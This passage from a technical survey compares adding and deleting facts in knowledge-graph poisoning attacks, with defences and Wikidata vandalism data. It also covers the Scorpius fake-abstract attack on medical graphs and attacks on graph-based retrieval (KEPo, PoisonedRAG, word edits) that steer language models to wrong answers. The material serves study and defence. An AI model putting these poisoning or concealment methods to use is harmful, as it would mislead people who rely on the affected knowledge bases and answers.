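A publisher can also sign the graph cryptographically. Signing each triple separately protects against forged additions, because an outsider can't produce a valid signature for a false triple. It doesn't reveal deletions, since the signatures on the remaining triples stay valid. To detect deletions, the publisher has to sign the whole list, so that removing any triple invalidates the signature, though the defender still learns only that the list has changed. Signatures don't stop an attacker who has permission to edit, because the publisher will sign the malicious changes too.

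### Looking for facts that ought to be there

A defender without an earlier copy of the graph can look for missing triples that the rest of the graph predicts. For example, the rule about birthplaces predicts Miyuki Sawashiro's Japanese nationality, so the absence of that triple would be a little suspicious. The defender can also use an embedding model to list unrecorded triples with high scores.

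A check for missing facts will mostly flag ordinary gaps rather than an attacker's deletions. Suppose a rule applies to 1,000 people and the graph records its conclusion for 800 of them. An attacker who deletes five of these conclusions raises the number of gaps from 200 to 205. A check for missing birthplaces would have flagged most of the people in Freebase.

The most damaging deletions in a sparse graph may also be the hardest to infer. They work because the graph contains little other evidence for the target, and the same lack of evidence can make the deleted triple unpredictable. In WN18RR, many targets depend on their reverse. Once (b, similar_to, a) is deleted, the only triple that would imply it is (a, similar_to, b), which is the target and so isn't in the training data. In a dense graph, other facts would often imply a deleted triple, but a single deletion did little damage there.

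The rule-based deletions of Zhao and colleagues should be easier to reconstruct, because they remove the conclusions of reliable rules and often leave the conditions in the graph. A defender could restore a conclusion by applying the rule again. But deleting many conclusions lowers the rule's confidence, from 0.8 to 0.3 in the earlier example, so a defender who learns the rules from the edited graph may discard the one they need. Using rules saved from an earlier version of the graph would avoid this.

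Restoring deleted triples before training could also undo part of the deletion's effect on the vectors, because training would no longer treat those triples as false. Leaving plausible unrecorded triples out of the false examples might be enough for that purpose. But a model that restores triples from its own predictions adds no new evidence, and its mistakes put false triples into the graph. Banerjee and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody had yet studied defences against attacks on knowledge graphs. In later experiments, Zhao's and Memariani's teams trained on the edited graph without trying to repair it first, so their results don't show how much restoration would help.

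### Edits away from the target

Zhang and colleagues designed their indirect attacks to avoid detection. They argue that a defender checking whether a prediction is trustworthy can at best check the facts about its two entities. If the attacker edits facts about neighbouring entities, the defender has to check those too, and the number of facts to check grows exponentially with distance from the two entities.

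The averages give a rough estimate of this growth. An entity occurs in about 7 training triples in WN18 and 65 in FB15k, so a target's two entities together occur in about 14 and 130. Their neighbours, where Zhang and colleagues placed the indirect edits, occur in about 100 and 8,500. The last row for each graph shows how much further MRR fell than under random edits of the same kind, as a range over TransE, TransR and RESCAL.

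| | Direct addition | Indirect addition | Direct deletion | Indirect deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18, triples to check | 14 | 100 | 14 | 100 |
| WN18, edits per target | 6 | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| WN18, fall in MRR | 0.09–0.19 | 0.02–0.10 | 0.25–0.38 | 0.04–0.09 |
| FB15k, triples to check | 130 | 8,500 | 130 | 8,500 |
| FB15k, edits per target | 8 | 60 | 4 | 20 |
| FB15k, fall in MRR | 0.00–0.03 | 0.02–0.03 | 0.06–0.07 | 0.04–0.05 |

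In WN18, the extra edits in an indirect attack cancel much of the gain in concealment. About 30% of the triples around the target are false after a direct attack (6 of about 20), and about 17% after an indirect one (20 of about 120). In FB15k, the share falls from about 6% to 0.7%, so indirect attacks are better hidden in this denser graph, though they also do less damage there. A defender who checks the whole graph has more to find after indirect attacks, since 60 additions for each of 100 targets make 6,000 false triples, compared with 800 after direct attacks.

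Comparing versions of the graph reveals every change, so placing an edit far from the target does little to hide it, but it does make the target harder to identify. Direct edits share an entity with the target, so six false triples about Joe suggest that the attacker cares about a prediction involving him. Zhang and colleagues point out that even a defender who could find every indirect edit would not know which prediction the attacker meant to change. The defender could train models with and without the suspicious triples and see which predictions change most. On FB15k-237, this would take several runs of each, because many predictions change between runs even when the training data is the same.

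### Measuring both edits on the same graph

No known study plants deletions and additions in the same knowledge graph and counts how many of each a defender finds. The nearest figures come from Trokhymovych and colleagues' dataset of Wikidata edits made between September 2021 and September 2023. Editors had reverted 35% of the revisions that removed something and 11% of those that inserted something. Reverts are rare, so the dataset includes only a random sample of the unreverted revisions. This makes both percentages higher than the real rates on Wikidata, but it shouldn't change which kind of edit was reverted more often. The revisions include changes to names and descriptions as well as triples. Revert rates also depend on both how often edits are bad and how often other editors notice, and unnoticed vandalism is counted as good edits.

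Wikidata's editors can see what each revision removed, which makes deletions much easier to find than in a graph without a history. A fair test would therefore have to run twice, once with the earlier version available and once with only the edited graph. In the second run, the defender would need an unedited graph with the usual gaps to measure how often a search for deleted triples raises a false alarm.

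## Who can add and who can delete in knowledge bases in use

In benchmarks, attackers can add or delete any triple within a budget. In a knowledge base in use, the edits an attacker can make depend on how facts get into it. Volunteers enter facts into some knowledge bases, and programs extract them from text for others. An employee or an intruder may also be able to change the stored triples directly.

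| Route | Adding a triple | Removing a triple |
|---|---|---|
| Open editing | Yes | Yes, but the edit history shows it |
| Planting a new document | Yes, if the extraction program picks up the fact | Rarely |
| Rewriting an existing source | Yes | Yes, if no other source states the fact |
| Direct access to the stored graph | Yes | Yes, unless the account can only insert |

### Open editing

Anyone can edit Wikidata, and a single edit can reach a large audience. In 2017, someone vandalised the entry for Bulgaria, and iPhones then gave the pop song "Despacito" as the country's national anthem.

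Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) limit their attacker to insertions in *RAG Safety*, partly because they believe that graphs such as Wikidata require extra permissions for deletion. The Wikidata edits that Trokhymovych and colleagues collected don't support this, at least for single facts, since editors without an account made about 74,000 of the removals, or 14%. Zhao, Chen and colleagues may have been thinking of deleting whole entries.

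| Type of change | Number in the dataset | Share reverted | Reverted changes | Share by editors without an account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 4,603,084 | 11% | about 506,000 | 7% |
| Change of a value | 1,093,665 | 29% | about 317,000 | 24% |
| Removal | 530,317 | 35% | about 186,000 | 14% |

Editors reverted removals at the highest rate, but about half of the changes they reverted were insertions, because people insert far more than they remove. Sampling the unreverted edits inflates the percentages but not the number of reverted changes. The counts add up to more than the dataset's 4.8 million revisions, so they probably refer to single changes. If so, a vandal who inserted ten false values at once would be counted ten times. Some reverted changes will also have been honest mistakes.

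Changing a value removes one triple and adds another, so a vandal can do both with one edit. Wikidata also lets editors give a statement the rank "deprecated" instead of removing it. Software that skips deprecated statements then loses the fact as if it had been deleted. The detector that Trokhymovych and colleagues built does not yet process changes of rank.

Volunteers called patrollers review edits using programs that rank the edits by risk. *Building Automated Vandalism Detection Tools for Wikidata* (Sarabadani, Halfaker and Taraborelli, 2017) describes one that caught 89% of vandalism while reducing the patrollers' workload by 98%. It relied heavily on who had made the edit. The 2025 detector makes more use of the edit's content. Patrollers using it would have to read 29% of the edits to catch 99% of the vandalism in its test data, compared with 55% for the system then in use. The 2025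 detector still considers the editor's record, so an attacker with an old account and many harmless edits would probably look less risky than a typical vandal.

An embedding model trains on a copy of the graph taken at one moment, so the longer a malicious edit lasts, the more likely it is to be in that copy. Suppose a company copies the graph once a week, at a time the attacker doesn't know. A false triple that editors remove after one day has a one in seven chance of getting into the copy, and one that lasts two days has a two in seven chance. The same odds apply to a deletion that editors undo. Trokhymovych and colleagues give no typical time to reversal, but they report that vandalism of non-English text lasts more than twice as long as vandalism of English text. Entries about people have a 46% higher revert rate than other entries.

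### Why a planted document mostly adds

Some graphs come from programs that extract triples from documents and pool them. A new document adds its triples to the pool without removing any others. To remove a fact, an attacker would have to change or withdraw every document that states it. Publishing a denial may not help, because the original triple stays in the pool.

Adding text can also delete a triple when a graph allows only one relation between two entities. One biomedical graph, for example, takes a majority vote when sentences disagree about how a drug relates to a disease. New sentences could outvote a relation that only one or two sentences support, replacing the old triple with a new one. They are unlikely to outvote a relation that hundreds of sentences support.

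### One false abstract among 3.8 million

In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) built that graph from 3,818,528 medical abstracts. It links 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes. They ranked the drugs for each disease with DistMult, ConvE and ComplEx, so their results apply directly to embeddings. The attacker wants a certain drug to look like a promising treatment.

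Yang and colleagues first inserted a single false link between a drug and a disease directly into the graph, without going through text. Before the insertion, 0.3% of the promoted drugs ranked first for their disease and 1.9% ranked in the top ten. Afterwards, 48.2% ranked first and 64.3% ranked in the top ten. Yang and colleagues rank all the drugs, as a scientist looking for a treatment might; filtered ranking would hide this effect. About half of the promoted drugs still did not rank first, although the models had trained on the false link itself. ConvE's rankings changed least, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the many parameters that its entities share.

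The researchers then tested whether a false abstract could get such a link into the graph. They took 2,000 unlinked drug–disease pairs, put each pair's names into real abstracts in place of the original drug and disease, and ran four extraction programs on the results. At least 30% of the pairs ended up linked. When they also replaced 60% of the words at random, which makes copying harder to recognise, at least 20% of the pairs were still linked.

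The full attack, Scorpius, chooses a missing link that would raise a drug's rank for a disease without looking too suspicious. The link need not be between the drug and the disease. Language models then write an abstract that states the link. Adding one such abstract to the 3.8 million real ones moved 71.3% of drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 into the top ten.

The targets came from the 80 drugs that the medical literature mentions most often, each paired with five diseases. Choosing common drugs probably made the attack harder, since Yang and colleagues found rare and new drugs easier to promote. Their finding fits CRIAGE's formula, since rare drugs have few triples. Graphs built from preprints were also more vulnerable than graphs of the same size built from peer-reviewed papers. A strict filter for suspicious links weakened the attack but also removed many real links.

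Scorpius only adds links. A company might also want to remove the link between a rival's drug and a disease, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

### Planted text and language models

Newer studies attack language models that look up facts in a graph before answering a question, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Most of these systems do not train a knowledge graph embedding. A false triple causes harm when the language model reads it, so the results show which edits are feasible but not how those edits would change learned vectors.

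According to *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025), turning documents into a graph makes older attacks with planted text less effective, but it also lets one planted text affect several questions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) confirm the first point in *KEPo* and offer an explanation. Planted sentences that state no relation between entities never enter the graph, and those that do enter often form a small cluster with few links to the rest, which the system rarely searches.

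The KEPo attack ties the false fact to a true one. The planted text presents the true fact as formerly true and the false fact as the latest update. The true triple stays in the graph, but the language model treats it as out of date. In a system of this kind, an addition can therefore have much of the effect of a deletion.

The table shows how often the system gave the attacker's answer, averaged over three sets of questions. PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG are earlier attacks designed for systems that search plain text. Local search looks up individual entities and relations, while global search ranks summaries of large parts of the graph.

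| Attacker's answer given | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, no graph | 79.8% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 52.4% | 61.7% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 57.8% | 65.3% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2% | 42.3% | 50.3% |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, local search | 40.1% | 54.1% | 72.2% |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, global search | 10.7% | 18.7% | 31.7% |

All three attacks work equally well on plain text but are less effective when the text reaches the model through a graph, with KEPo weakening the least. Global search is the most resistant, probably because a few planted sentences hardly change the summary of a large part of the graph.

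### Rewriting a source

An attacker who can edit an existing text can remove facts as well as add them. If a sentence is the only source of a triple, changing the sentence deletes the triple and may put a false one in its place. The triple survives if other documents repeat the fact. This attack is suited to sources that outsiders can edit, such as Wikipedia, and is of little use against published papers.

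In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of the attack. The first rewrites a few passages to change the answers to chosen questions. It succeeded for an average of 91% of the questions across three texts, compared with 70% for PoisonedRAG, which adds text. However, the attacker needs to know a lot about the documents, which is why Chen's team left this attack out of the KEPo comparison.

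The second version is meant to spoil the whole graph. It changes words such as pronouns so that the extraction program no longer recognises two mentions as the same entity. Wen and colleagues changed 60 words in a 134,072-word text about the Russo-Ukrainian War and 32 words in *The Little Prince*. The number of triples in each graph hardly changed, but most of the triples were different. The losses and gains below are calculated from the totals and the share of triples that survived.

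| Triples in the graph | Before | After | Kept | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War article, Microsoft GraphRAG | 379 | 390 | 105 | 274 | 285 |
| War article, LightRAG | 388 | 378 | 56 | 332 | 322 |
| *The Little Prince*, Microsoft GraphRAG | 119 | 121 | 42 | 77 | 79 |
| *The Little Prince*, LightRAG | 175 | 167 | 41 | 134 | 126 |

The edits probably did not cause all of this turnover. For the war article in Microsoft GraphRAG, each changed word would have had to remove between four and five triples. That could happen if an edit splits a well-connected entity in two. But a language model extracts the triples, and it may word them differently each time it processes the same text. Wen and colleagues do not report building the graph twice from the unedited text as a control, so it is unknown how much of the turnover the attack caused.

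Accuracy fell from 95% to 50% with Microsoft GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% with LightRAG. The effect on answers has a better control, in which swapping words for synonyms left accuracy at 85% in both systems. Each text had only 20 to 30 questions, so a fall of 45 points means roughly 9 to 14 more wrong answers. The experiment doesn't separate the harm done by lost triples from the harm done by new ones.

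### Direct access to the stored graph

Someone with full write access to the database can add and delete triples, as benchmark attackers can. However, an administrator can allow an account to insert records without allowing it to delete any. An extraction program may need only insert permission, and an attacker who took over a program restricted in this way could add triples but not remove them.

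Zhao, Chen and colleagues insert false triples directly into extracts from Freebase that language models then use to answer questions. Each question has its own extract of about 4,200 triples, and the attacker may add up to 20, or about 0.5%. The attacker sees the graph and the question but has no access to the system and doesn't know the right answer. The false triples lead from the entity in the question to one of five wrong but plausible answers. As a baseline, the researchers insert 20 random false triples about the same entity.

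The table gives F1 scores on WebQSP, a set of 1,628 questions. F1 combines precision, the share of the system's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the right answers that the system gives.

| F1 on WebQSP | No attack | Random additions | Chosen additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70.3% | 67.4% | 38.1% |
| GCR | 71.1% | 70.1% | 63.9% |
| G-retriever | 52.4% | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.9% | 66.1% | 50.2% |

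Adding random triples did little harm, so the choice of triples matters here too. The systems retrieved at least one false triple for over 90% of the questions, but the language model didn't always base its answer on it. In GCR, a general-purpose model chooses the final answer, and Zhao, Chen and colleagues think this is why it was more robust than RoG, which relies on a model trained specifically for the graph.

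For RoG, precision fell from 74% to 34%, but recall only from 76% to 64%. The system still found most of the right answers but mixed wrong ones in with them, as one would expect from an attack that leaves every true triple in place. The share of questions for which RoG gave exactly the right set of answers fell from 46% to 9%, but this overstates the damage because a single extra wrong answer counts as a failure. Deleting the triples that lead to the right answer would presumably lower recall more, unless the language model can supply the answer from its training.

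Zhao, Chen and colleagues could have tested this on the same extracts, but their attacker only adds facts. None of the other studies of language models and graphs described above measures deletion on its own either, so direct comparisons of addition and deletion still come only from the benchmarks.

An owner may also insert false facts on purpose. *Making Theft Useless* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) proposes this as protection against theft. Its system selects entities so that every triple contains at least one of them, then attaches plausible false facts to these entities, some found with link prediction models. A secret key lets the owner's software filter out all the false facts before the language model reads anything. In tests, systems running on a stolen copy answered about 5% of questions correctly, while authorised users got the same results as with the clean graph. After attempts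 to clean the stolen copy, 80% of the false facts remained.

Wang and colleagues add far more false triples than an attacker with a small budget could, so their figures are of little use for judging small attacks. But adding is more practical than deleting in their scheme, because the owner can undo an addition by filtering out the false triple, whereas a deleted fact would have to be stored elsewhere, and that second store would need protection too.
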